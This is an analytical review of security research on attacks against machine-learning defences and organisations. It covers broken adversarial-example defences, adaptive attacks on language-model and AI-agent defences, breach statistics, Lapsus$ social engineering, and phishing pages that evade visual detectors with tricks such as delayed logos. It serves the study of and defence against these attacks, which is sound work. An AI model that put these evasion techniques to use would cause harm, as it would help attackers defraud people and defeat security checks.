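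The weak point in this division of labour is its assumption that engineers fix simple flaws once they know about them. The receipt trick that Anderson described kept working for years after a bank first lost money to it. Explaining why organisations leave known remedies unused requires studying many organisations, which an engineer repairing one help desk cannot do.

### What attacks teach about models

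Some researchers would study adversarial examples even if no criminal ever used one. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide treats them as a measure of how far machines are from human abilities. A model may beat people on ordinary inputs yet do no better than random guessing after changes that would not mislead even an uninformed person. This suggests that the model reaches its decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. The comparison is imperfect, because people who see an image only briefly also seem to fall for some adversarial examples.

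The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any human. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) starts from an earlier attack that beats such programs with a strategy regular enough for people to understand, copy and teach beginners to resist. One defence produced a program that never lost to the original attacker, but the paper still describes good worst-case performance as an unsolved problem for AI systems in general. The programs' results against ordinary opponents would not have revealed this problem.

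Attacks have also led to theory. Gilmer and colleagues describe an earlier study, which Gilmer co-wrote, of an artificial dataset with many dimensions. Models that made fewer than one error per hundred million ordinary inputs still had errors that an attacker could reliably find. On that dataset, the small distance to the nearest error followed from the error rate. The models were already close to the best robustness that their error rates allowed, so they could become much more robust only by becoming more accurate. Researchers have not shown that this strict relationship holds for real photographs.

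People make similar claims about software. Bratus, Arce and colleagues, in *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering Textbooks*, say that exploiting flaws has led to a much better understanding of what makes a computer trustworthy. *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research* argues that searching for flaws is valuable partly because it trains engineers to think about how systems fail. Neither claim depends on an attack being difficult, and the Go strategy is informative partly because a human can carry it out.

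### Published defences that failed

The best evidence for strong testing comes from defences that passed weak tests. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call "obfuscated gradients". A defence might, for example, round every number in an image before classifying it. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the model's answer, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow and stops without finding the adversarial examples that still exist.

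One remedy was to calculate the gradients as though the rounding step did nothing, then try the resulting image on the complete defence. With this and two other techniques, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The partially defeated model kept 55% of its accuracy in practice. The better of the two defences that did not hide their gradients used adversarial training, and it still classified 47% of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues included every accepted paper that met their criteria, rather than picking their targets as some studies do, so seven of nine defences at least partially defeated is a fair measure of that year's conference.

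The abstract of Carlini (2019), *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, consists of the word "No." AmI was a method for detecting adversarial images of faces, and the NeurIPS 2018 conference had placed its paper among the top 3% of submissions. It compared a face-recognition network with a copy in which certain neurons had more influence, and rejected any image on which the two disagreed, including 9.9% of genuine images. Carlini made an adversarial image for the original network without trying to evade the detector, checked whether it also fooled the copy, and started again if it did not. He succeeded with every image, after a median of 25 attempts. If the attempts were alike and independent, each had a roughly 3% chance of success, so a tester who tried once per image would have reported that the defence stopped about 97% of attacks.

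By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen such defences from leading conferences to illustrate a range of ideas, and got round all of them. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. The designers of one detector had tested it with an attack that combined four goals, two of them hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for the right blend of an ordinary image and an adversarial one, which reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without triggering the detector. Another defence, whose designers seemed to have "done everything right", kept some of its accuracy. An attack with a better-chosen goal reduced it from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other.

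IEEE S&P, one of the top security conferences, accepted a defence called Sabre for its 2024 meeting. Sabre's designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that one line of their test code replaced the model's useful gradients with a poor approximation. After he changed that line, accuracy under attack fell to 0% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he also let the attack run for 100 steps instead of seven.

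A careful reader could have spotted the problem without running any code. The paper reported higher accuracy under some attacks than under none, although an attacker could always choose to do nothing. It also reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, as Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of middle grey, so the attacker could turn all the images into the same grey square, leaving any model to guess with about 10% accuracy.

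Sabre's designers released three revised versions, and Carlini attacked each using a similarly small edit, with varying success. Against the MNIST version of the first revision, the attack succeeded on only 21% of images, which was still worse for Sabre than the 13% published for its rounding step alone. The last edit, a single minus sign, reduced accuracy to 4%.

These failures support the demand for strong tests, since weak ones had made worthless defences look excellent. They also complicate it, because the strongest attack was often a simple one that nobody had tried. Carlini came to see his own early attack as "too complicated". It used 10,000 steps of optimisation and twenty rounds of tuning, and he now says that plain gradient descent works well enough. Simple attacks also help testers because they are easier to diagnose when they fail. Even so, the attacks needed full access to the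 model and somebody who understood why the earlier tests had failed. Their targets were research prototypes, so they are weak evidence of what criminals could do to a product.

Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that no automated tool could replace an expert who studies each defence now looks too strong. In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of AI agents broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than thirty earlier ones, mostly by recombining and tuning them. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

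### Defences against weak attackers

Carlini says Sabre's designers told him they had meant it to resist only the particular attacks in their paper, not future ones. Researchers disagree about whether such a defence is worth publishing.

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and call stopping them "an absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and David Wagner had tested defences against such attackers in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against them. They later regretted not making that clear and asked others not to cite their work to justify such tests.

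Sethumadhavan argues with an imaginary reviewer, "Rev. B", who believes that a defence is useless unless it counters the strongest attackers. He exaggerates Rev. B for comic effect. Having served on nearly twenty conference committees, he says that no real reviewer is quite like this, though he occasionally sees a resemblance. He replies that attackers range from people who download other people's programs to governments with large budgets, and that builders design houses to keep out petty thieves, not to withstand nuclear weapons. He adds that older, simpler attacks persist after better ones appear, because advanced attacks take a lot of engineering and break easily. He makes an exception for an advanced attack that can be automated and used on a large class of systems.

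That exception accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose 1,000 criminals each expect to make $50 from a website, and adapting their attack to a new defence would take $10,000 of expert work. None of them will pay for it, so the defence stops them all. But if one of them does the work and sells the result to the others for $20 each, he can take in nearly $20,000 and they still make $30 each. A defence against weak attackers is therefore worth little where one expert's work serves everybody, as with Sabre, which took one line of code to break. It can still be valuable where every target needs a new adaptation, as may happen with hardware.

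Rev. B also thinks defences that somebody will break within a year are not worth accepting. Sethumadhavan answers that several broken defences may work in combination. In machine learning, however, Tramèr and colleagues found that often only one or two parts of a complex defence mattered, and that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Weak defences have a better record where the defender can keep responding. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who has to move first gives the defender examples to learn from. They praise a spam filter designed to catch deliberately misspelled words. A determined spammer could still have got past it, but it stopped a trick that was common at the time, and its designers did not need to claim that it would stop every other attack.

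Many newer papers make broader claims on similar evidence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most tests of defences for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email, still use a fixed attack. Yet Nasr and colleagues had already bypassed twelve language-model defences with adaptive attacks. According to the survey, most papers also do not report how often a defence blocks legitimate actions. In its example, a defence stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate actions. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions were attacks, this defence would stop 95 of them and block 3,960 legitimate actions.

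## What attackers do against ordinary software and organisations

The economic case against much security research assumes that intruders take the easiest route that works. Companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly figures on how the intruders got in. For years the best-known survey supported this assumption fairly directly, because stolen passwords were the most common way in, but software flaws overtook them in 2026.

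### How intruders get in

That survey is the Data Breach Investigations Report from Verizon, a US telecommunications company. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). It includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches started with an exploited software flaw, which put flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Another 13% started with stolen credentials, mostly passwords, according to TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026).

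Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, reports similar figures in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on its consultants' investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 32%, followed by voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee, at 11%. Stolen credentials accounted for 9% and email phishing for 6%, according to SecurityWeek. In another 10% of cases, somebody had already compromised the victim, and the figures do not show how that first intruder got in. The percentages exclude investigations that never established the attackers' route, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes.

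The close agreement on exploited flaws is partly luck. Mandiant has ranked them first for six years running, while Verizon ranked credentials first until 2026. The two companies see different victims, and neither has a random sample of organisations. Verizon combines its own cases with data from law enforcement, incident responders and industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, whereas Mandiant counts only its own investigations.

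| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw (Verizon) | 20% (2025 edition) | 31% (2026 edition) |
| Breaches that involved stolen credentials (Verizon) | Nearly 38% (2024 edition) | 39% (2026 edition) |
| Intrusions that began with email phishing (Mandiant) | 14% (2024) | 6% (2025) |

The 13% in the middle row counts only breaches in which stolen credentials were the first recorded step, so it doesn't show that intruders have largely given up on passwords. Stolen credentials appear at some point in 39% of the breaches in the 2026 edition, according to Passwork, a company that sells password software and so has an interest in the subject. In the 2024 edition, nearly 38% of 10,626 breaches used compromised credentials, more than double the share for phishing or exploited flaws, according to Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024).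 If the two counts are comparable, intruders use stolen passwords about as often as before, but more of them now start with something else.

Even an attack that exploits a flaw can be simple, since the intruder may be using a ready-made tool. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers think exploitation rose mainly because organisations fell behind with patching, and only secondarily because of help from AI. The average time to patch a flaw grew by almost two weeks, which gives people who copy others' exploits more time to use them. Mandiant likewise attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, though this broad category could include both a help desk worker being fooled and a server being neglected.

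### Why most people escape attack

If intruders used every weakness available to them, there would be far more victims. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why there are not more. Most of the two billion people then online ignored most security advice. In one survey, 20% of respondents had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet, according to estimates, fewer than 5% of users lost control of an account each year.

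The usual view is that security is only as strong as its weakest link, because an attacker will look for that link and use it. Florêncio and Herley reply that this cannot be true of everybody, since there are far fewer attackers than users. In their model, an attacker tries one method on a large group of people and makes a profit only if:

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) > C(n)

Here p₁ is the chance that the method works on the first person, G₁ is what the attacker could take from that person, and so on for all n people. The chance that a bank or other service stops the theft is s, and C(n) is the cost of attacking the whole group, including the people on whom the method fails. If enough people are careful, the method loses money and nobody uses it, which protects careless people too.

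Suppose 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as their password. A program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these three facts are independent, the method works on one customer in a million. It is easy to think of, so suppose 100 attackers try it. They all get into the same accounts and share the money. If each account holds $100, an attacker who tries a million customers will collect $1 on average. The facts are probably not fully independent, because people who post their dog's name may be careless in other ways, but even if the method worked on a hundred times as many customers, each attacker would collect only $100 per million customers tried.

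The model also explains why criminals may ignore a sophisticated attack that works. Researchers had shown how to make a shop's card terminal accept a payment as though the customer had entered the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use this attack, since European shops also accepted American cards that lacked PIN protection.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) later separated attacks whose cost hardly grows with the number of victims, such as bulk phishing email, from those that need work on each victim, such as telephone fraud and emails that use research about the recipient. A criminal who relies on the second kind has to choose victims well. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts, the criminal must find a sign that is 500 times as common among profitable people as among the rest. For comparison,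 a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

An attack that is hopeless as a way to rob the public can still be a good way to rob large companies, because it is much easier to tell that a large company is worth attacking than that a stranger is. A large company plainly has money and data, and it usually has a help desk that attackers can call. Such calls have caused a lot of trouble.

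Florêncio and Herley deliberately leave out attackers who want revenge or fame, or who target one particular victim, so their model cannot predict what spies will do.

### Why most software flaws go unused

Criminals ignore most software flaws, just as they ignore most people. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier research that found web attackers used about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, or 0.2%. The figure is old, and it is a minimum because researchers can count only the exploitation that somebody detects. CISA's list of known exploited flaws has the same limit.

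Allodi and his co-authors explain the low figure by assuming that attackers dislike work. Writing an exploit takes a lot of effort, while keeping it in use takes little. The exploit gradually loses value as the owners of vulnerable machines install patches. The number of machines it can still reach after time t is:

N × θ × e^(−λt)

N is the number of machines, θ is the share that had the flaw at the start, and λ is the patching rate. If 100,000 machines have the flaw and λ is 0.38 per month, about 10,000 are still unpatched after six months.

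A criminal with a working exploit has reason to buy another when the old one earns too little or the new one gives access to machines the old one never could. A second flaw in the same version of a program gives access to no additional machines, so the model predicts that criminals who attack in bulk will use only one flaw per version. It also predicts that they will wait longer to switch when a new exploit is expensive and switch sooner when each machine is worth more.

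Allodi and colleagues tested this with records from Symantec, an antivirus company, which covered more than a million machines for up to three years each. They compared successive attacks on similar machines and sorted the pairs into three kinds:

| Second attack in the pair | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|
| Uses the same flaw again | Highest |
| Uses a different flaw in a different version of the same program | Lower |
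| Uses a different flaw in the same version | Lowest |

Attacks that reused the same flaw were the most common for every type of software. The rest of the predicted order held for plug-ins, was unclear for server software and failed for Internet Explorer. The failure came entirely from one pair of flaws with nearly identical exploit code, so the second exploit took almost no work to write. That fits the idea of work-averse attackers, although the researchers proposed this explanation only after seeing the result. Even when two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit as the first about 20% of the time.

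A further test, on 2.3 million observations, related the number of machines attacked to the time between attacks and to the difficulty and impact of the flaws. With victim type controlled for, the effects were in the directions the model predicted, but they explained only about a tenth of the variation, so most of what determines the size of an attack lies outside the model. The same pattern could also have other causes. For example, there may be only a few people who can write reliable exploits, and they may be busy, although Allodi and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the competitive underground markets that sell such tools.

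The records have two other weaknesses. The researchers assembled them in 2013, and the comparison includes an attack only if Symantec had a signature for it that corresponded to a known flaw. Exploits that nobody had recognised are therefore missing, so the study, though good evidence about criminals who attack in bulk, is weak evidence about anyone who tries to stay hidden.

### The Lapsus$ intrusions

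Averages also don't show how an intrusion develops after the first step. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, traced this for Lapsus$, a loose group that broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. Its targets included Samsung, Uber and Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, according to SC Media's *Lapsus$ report recommends federal agencies clamp down on SIM swapping*. The group had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers.

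The Cyber Safety Review Board consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals for its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). It also looked at several related groups, because it was often hard to tell which group was behind an attack.

The intruders typically started by learning how a company worked, partly from public information about its staff. Some bought working passwords from criminals who specialise in selling access. Others phoned the help desk and persuaded the person who answered to reset a password. If a login also required approval on a phone, they sent the employee repeated requests, sometimes late at night, until the employee approved one.

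Lapsus$ also used "SIM swaps", in which a criminal gets a phone company to move a victim's number to the criminal's own SIM card, and so receives codes texted to the victim. Members collected victims' personal details, in some cases by posing as police officers with an emergency request. They then took over the accounts of phone-company employees and used the company's own software to move the numbers. Each step depended on somebody trusting the wrong person, and none required a new technical discovery.

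These methods were not always cheap. Lapsus$ offered insiders at phone companies as much as $20,000 a week to carry out SIM swaps. That is a lot for an attack that takes little expertise, though some of the companies it helped to reach had very large security budgets. In *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023), Board member Rob Joyce still called the techniques "surprisingly low-cost and well-known".

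Once inside, the intruders needed more technical skill. They searched for credentials and found administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet and access keys in chat messages. An estimated 40% to 60% of Lapsus$'s intrusions also involved exploiting Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a company network. Some of the related groups had tools that could disable security software. But every flaw investigators saw the groups exploit was already well known and had a patch.

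The damage was sometimes severe. Intruders took source code for more than 250 projects from one technology company. They stole and deleted 50 terabytes of data, including a Covid-19 database, from a government agency outside the US. In at least one other case, they carelessly boasted about their access before they had finished copying the data, which let the victim shut them out.

Lapsus$ tried to take over phone accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department staff, but extra protection on those accounts stopped the group. Companies that used an app or a physical token for the second login check did better than those that relied on text messages. These fairly ordinary defences already exist, which supports the view that organisations could stop many intruders without new research.

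Lapsus$ used well-known methods because they worked, but the group is poor evidence that intruders maximise profit. The FBI found no sign that anybody had paid it a ransom, although other experts told the Board that some victims had. Researchers suggested fame, amusement and politics as other motives. One member, an 18-year-old from Oxford, leaked clips of an unreleased game while on bail, according to Lanterman (2023).

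The Lapsus$ case is also unusually visible. The group announced its attacks on a public channel with tens of thousands of followers and let those followers vote on whom to attack next, which gave investigators more material than a quieter group could have. The Cyber Safety Review Board approached only victims that had already disclosed an attack, and some declined to take part.

### A similar campaign in 2025

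Telephone intrusions continued after the arrests. In the first half of 2025, a group that Mandiant calls UNC6040 phoned employees of companies that kept their data in online business software. FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report* describes how the callers persuaded employees to hand over credentials and authorise an application that looked legitimate but that the attackers controlled. The attackers did not need a flaw in the software because the employees had in effect granted them access.

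A considerable time after the thefts, the victims received extortion notes under the name ShinyHunters, demanding payment to keep the stolen data private. Mandiant tracks the extortion as a separate operation. UNC6040 waited longer than Lapsus$, which often announced a theft almost at once. FIR Risk calls the campaign sophisticated because it had several phases, but it was a simple attack by the definition used here because it took careful planning rather than specialist technical knowledge.

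### Zero-days and quiet intruders

Some intruders pay for sophisticated attacks. According to Vauda's *Failure got cheap*, the exploit broker Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a complete set of exploits that can take over an iPhone, and up to $5 million for Android. A buyer who paid $7 million and used the exploits on 50 people would spend $140,000 per person. Few ordinary criminals could recover that, but an intelligence agency might consider it reasonable for a target whose phone it could not otherwise reach. These are advertised maximums, so they show that somebody expects demand at such prices, but not how many exploits are sold.

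The timing of exploitation also counts against the idea that intruders mostly wait for published flaws. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives Mandiant's estimate of the average time to exploitation as minus seven days, so on average attackers used a flaw a week before its patch came out. That average does not mean that most of the flaws were zero-days. If attackers start using nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is also minus seven. But the average can be negative only if attackers found or bought some of the flaws before the public heard of them, and prompt patching would have come too late for those.

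The number of zero-days found does not show how common zero-day attacks are. Investigators can count a zero-day only after someone has caught it in use, and attackers may use a single one against one dissident or thousands of companies. States and spyware sellers have good reason to use theirs sparingly, because each use risks exposing a flaw that cost millions. A low count could therefore mean that zero-day attacks are rare or that they usually go undetected.

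Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers got jobs at companies under false pretences. These figures cover only intruders who were caught, so they leave out any who are still inside or who left without a trace.

Differences in visibility can considerably distort the recorded share of each type of intrusion. Suppose victims discover 90% of 1,000 noisy intrusions and 20% of 200 quiet ones. The records will contain 900 noisy cases and 40 quiet ones, so quiet intrusions will appear to be 4% of the total when their true share is 17%. Extortion makes the difference in visibility larger, since a criminal who wants a ransom has to tell the victim about the theft.

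Simple attacks can also be quiet. The North Korean workers gained access by applying for jobs, without using an exploit, and stayed hidden about as long as spies did. Simple attacks can go uncounted for other reasons too. The banks Anderson described blamed customers for withdrawals that thieves had made, and the Cyber Safety Review Board complains of "chronic underreporting" by companies. Incident data therefore overrepresents noisy attacks, rather than simple attacks as such. It probably still misses a larger share of skilled intrusions than of simple ones, because attackers use skill partly to avoid detection.

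### Share of incidents and share of harm

Even a complete list of intrusions would not show which kind does the most damage. Suppose 95 intrusions cost their victims $100,000 each and five cost $10 million each. Those five would account for 84% of the losses. If sophisticated attackers choose the most valuable targets, their share of the harm will be larger than their share of the cases. Harm from espionage is especially hard to add up, because the victim may lose no money and the damage may be military or political.

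Simple attacks could equally be the most damaging. Lapsus$ got in by ordinary means and helped to destroy or expose data on a very large scale. Verizon and Mandiant classify intrusions by how they began, which is a poor guide to how much the intruder went on to steal. Comparing the damage would require a record of the losses in each case, and many victims do not know their losses or prefer not to disclose them.

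Each attack method's share of breaches also depends on what defenders already do. If every company patched its servers within a day, exploited flaws would cause very few breaches, and a manager who saw only the percentages might decide that patching was a waste of money. Similarly, a low share for zero-days could reflect years of work that made them expensive. The value of a defence depends on what intruders would do without it, which a company can't learn from last year's breaches alone.

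## What attackers do against machine-learning systems

Surveys of network break-ins are a poor place to look for attacks on machine learning, because a criminal can get a fake login page past a machine-learning filter without breaking into a network. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, is a more obvious place to look. It held more than 1,600 reports when Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In their 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said they could find no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

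Two keyword searches could easily miss incidents described in other words, and companies have little reason to announce that their filters failed. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore also asked a security company for records from a detector in use.

### One month of phishing pages

The company's detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a well-known website to collect passwords. Several image classifiers check each page for signs such as a familiar logo or a login form, and together they produce a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. The system handles pages with clear scores automatically and sends doubtful ones to human analysts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and its scores were inconclusive for 9,174 of them, counting only the 40 websites that phishers imitated most.

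Two of the researchers went through screenshots of the doubtful pages, asking whether each could be an adversarial example, and stopped when they had found 100 candidates. By then they had looked at 4,600. The pages they discarded, about 98% of the total, were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo. The 100 candidates contained these tricks:

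| Trick | Pages (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Cropping, blurring, stretching and masking interfere with software that reads text from images, and phishers have used such methods for decades. These methods require no knowledge of the model, which suits phishers because they would find it hard to learn how this detector had judged a page. They would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether it was blocklisted.

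The way the researchers chose the pages limits what they could find. A page that fooled the detector completely would get a low phishing score, and the system would let it through without consulting an analyst. The most successful optimised attacks would therefore be missing from the 9,174 doubtful pages. The researchers also picked their 100 candidates by eye, which works for blurred logos but not for changes too small to see. Their study is good evidence that phishers use crude tricks with some success, but much weaker evidence that they use only those.

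### The spam filter at Facebook

Spam on Facebook has to get past checks on automation, accounts and behaviour before a content classifier examines it. Suppose each of these four layers stops 80% of the spam that reaches it, so that 16 of every 10,000 posts get through. A spammer who learns to fool the content classifier every time will get 80 through, because the earlier layers will still stop the rest. Beating any other layer instead would bring the same fivefold gain, and buying more convincing accounts may well be cheaper than optimising images against a model the spammer cannot see.

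The real layers are not independent. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that if the account check gives a suspicious but uncertain result, it can limit the account's activity before a later layer acts. Facebook also varies its response, which gives a blocked spammer even less to learn from. It may ban the user, remove the post, require proof that the user is human, or wait, and it may treat two copies of the same post differently.

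A reviewer of the paper objected that a spammer uploading a picture looks much like the millions of people who upload pictures every day. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that a careful spammer who posts rarely is hard to detect, but replied that few people who see a spam post buy anything. Spammers therefore have to post in bulk to make money, they argued, and imitating ordinary users costs too much for what each post earns.

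This answer does not cover people who really are ordinary users. Somebody who wants to post a single forbidden picture from a genuine account will probably pass the first three layers without trying, and then only has to beat the content classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach this layer to be of that kind. Such a user could gain a lot by attacking that one model.

### Evasion or outdated logos

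Later research on phishing used far more pages. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on up to 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. These detectors compare a page's logo, or a screenshot of the whole page, with a list of known brands. Most of them are research systems, so the phishers were probably not trying to evade them in particular.

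Ji and colleagues examined by hand 6,000 phishing pages that six detectors had missed, 1,000 for each detector. They counted causes only for the four detectors that use logos, because a whole screenshot contains too many elements to single out one as the cause. In 2,402 of those 4,000 cases, the page differed visibly from the genuine site. For example, phishers had removed the logo (217 pages), changed its colours (203) or combined it with another logo (282). In the other 1,598 cases, the logo looked much like the real one.

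Some of the visible differences may not have been tricks. The largest group, with 458 pages, had outdated logos. A phisher might choose an old logo to confuse detectors, or might just be reusing a page made years earlier. A detector's list of logos can also be out of date, and many of the misses by one detector, Phishpedia, came from this kind of poor maintenance. After Ji and colleagues added 103 images to its list of 3,064 logos and retrained it, Phishpedia caught 42,207 more phishing pages out of 312,355, which raised its detection rate from 74% to 88%.

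Any optimised attacks would most likely be among the pages whose logos looked right. A detector called PhishIntention located the logo correctly on 377 such pages and still missed them, but many of these misses had another explanation. When Ji and colleagues excluded pages that had failed the detector's other checks, such as whether the page asks for a password, only 28 were left. Nearly all of these had similarity scores between 0.6 and the 0.83 that PhishIntention required.

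Ji and colleagues write that such results "could indicate" adversarial manipulation. But a logo that the detector fails to match will normally score below the threshold, whatever the reason. A picture that somebody has copied and compressed several times might score in the same range.

The same paper also reports laboratory tests, which show what an attacker could do rather than what criminals have done. Ji and colleagues altered the logos on the pages of 110 brands and gave the pages deceptive web addresses. Phishpedia's detection rate depended heavily on the alteration:

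| Change to the logo | Pages that Phishpedia detected |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Rotation | 66% |
| Computed perturbation (five methods) | 53% to 62% |
| Blurring | 32% |
| Removal | 11% |

Removing the logo did much more damage than any of the computed perturbations, though some other crude changes had almost no effect. The comparison somewhat favours logo removal, because Ji and colleagues designed the perturbations against one model and then tried them on others. A perturbation designed against Phishpedia itself might have worked better. They did not test whether people would trust a page with no logo.

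### Logos that appear late

A phisher can avoid that problem by hiding the logo only until the detector has taken its screenshot. Visual detectors judge a page from a screenshot, which is taken about two seconds after the page opens in the few research papers that give a time. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, a paper for the 2026 EuroS&P security conference, Yuan, Rado and colleagues delayed the logo so that it was incomplete at that moment and appeared in full afterwards.

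When no more than a quarter of the logo was visible in the screenshot, PhishIntention and Phishpedia went from detecting all 24 test pages to detecting none. Against PhishLLM, a newer detector that uses a language model, the attack succeeded on about 70% of pages, after subtracting those the detector would have missed anyway. Hiding the logo did not help against VisualPhishNet, which compares whole screenshots, but delaying the background image as well had some effect.

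These demonstrations used a small set of pages that the researchers had altered themselves. They started with 991 real phishing pages from May 2025. PhishIntention recognised 125 of these and missed the other 866 even without alterations, because they imitated brands that were not on its list or were too recent. Only 24 of the 125 still displayed properly offline. The fall from 100% to 0% therefore applies only to the minority of phishing pages that PhishIntention could catch before any alteration.

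Delaying the logo on a phishing page is a simple attack that takes ordinary web programming and no access to the detector. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on visual phishing detection and found that none had tested it, although a few mentioned that attackers might interfere with how a page loads. The Phishpedia and PhishIntention papers had tested their detectors against gradient-based attacks, which are more sophisticated.

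Criminals may have used slow-loading pages before researchers tested the idea. Yuan and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who in 2019, before visual detectors became popular, found phishing pages designed to load slowly. Yuan and colleagues also looked again at the 100 pages from the 2022 phishing study and found several incomplete screenshots, including one of a fake Microsoft login page with only part of its background. They could not establish that the missing content was why the detector had been unsure, and a slow server could have produced the same screenshot.

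A detector could wait longer before taking its screenshot, but new pages would then reach blocklists more slowly, and a phisher could lengthen the delay. Yuan and colleagues built a browser extension that keeps taking screenshots and warns the user when a logo appears late. It warned on 23 of their 24 pages. They accept that it could raise false alarms on genuine pages whose pictures change, and that a phisher could wait until it stops taking screenshots.

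### Whether people notice

A phishing page has to fool both a person and a detector, and tricks that help with one can hurt with the other. For *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people and told them the study was about phishing. Half saw genuine pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw genuine pages mixed with evasive phishing pages. The researchers made some of the evasive pages themselves and drew others from 28 of the 100 real pages in the 2022 study.

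Participants recognised the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing. Of the four alterations the researchers made themselves, only added typing errors made participants more likely to recognise a page as phishing; a new background image did not, although it is a much larger change. Participants who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at spotting fakes of it, perhaps because they were overconfident.

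Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) got a more worrying result in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* They showed 126 people screenshots of 18 real phishing pages that had evaded part of a commercial detector, along with two genuine pages, and did not mention phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5.

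The choice of pages and the lack of a warning could both explain the difference. The security company had supplied hundreds of evasive pages, most so poorly made that Draganovic and colleagues thought they would make most people suspicious. They chose some convincing pages as well as poor ones, and showed the convincing ones first so that participants would not become suspicious early on. Their averages therefore do not show how often a typical evasive page succeeds. In both studies people judged screenshots, without the email or message that would normally bring them to the page.

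The delayed-logo study used videos instead, so that people could watch the pages load. Its 247 participants first compared normal and delayed versions of a page without any mention of phishing, and rated 73% of the pairs as similar or identical. After the researchers explained that phishing sites may tamper with loading, participants still said they would trust or somewhat trust the page in 72% of the videos. That figure was lowest, at 57%, for pages that combined several effects and took five seconds to load.

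Phishers therefore have a reason to prefer changes that people do not notice. Suppose an unaltered page gets past a filter 10% of the time and fools 40% of the people who then see it, so 100 attempts produce four victims. Suppose also that a page with a blurred logo gets past the filter 50% of the time but fools only 20% of the people who see it, which produces ten victims. A change that got past the filter just as often without arousing suspicion would produce twenty.

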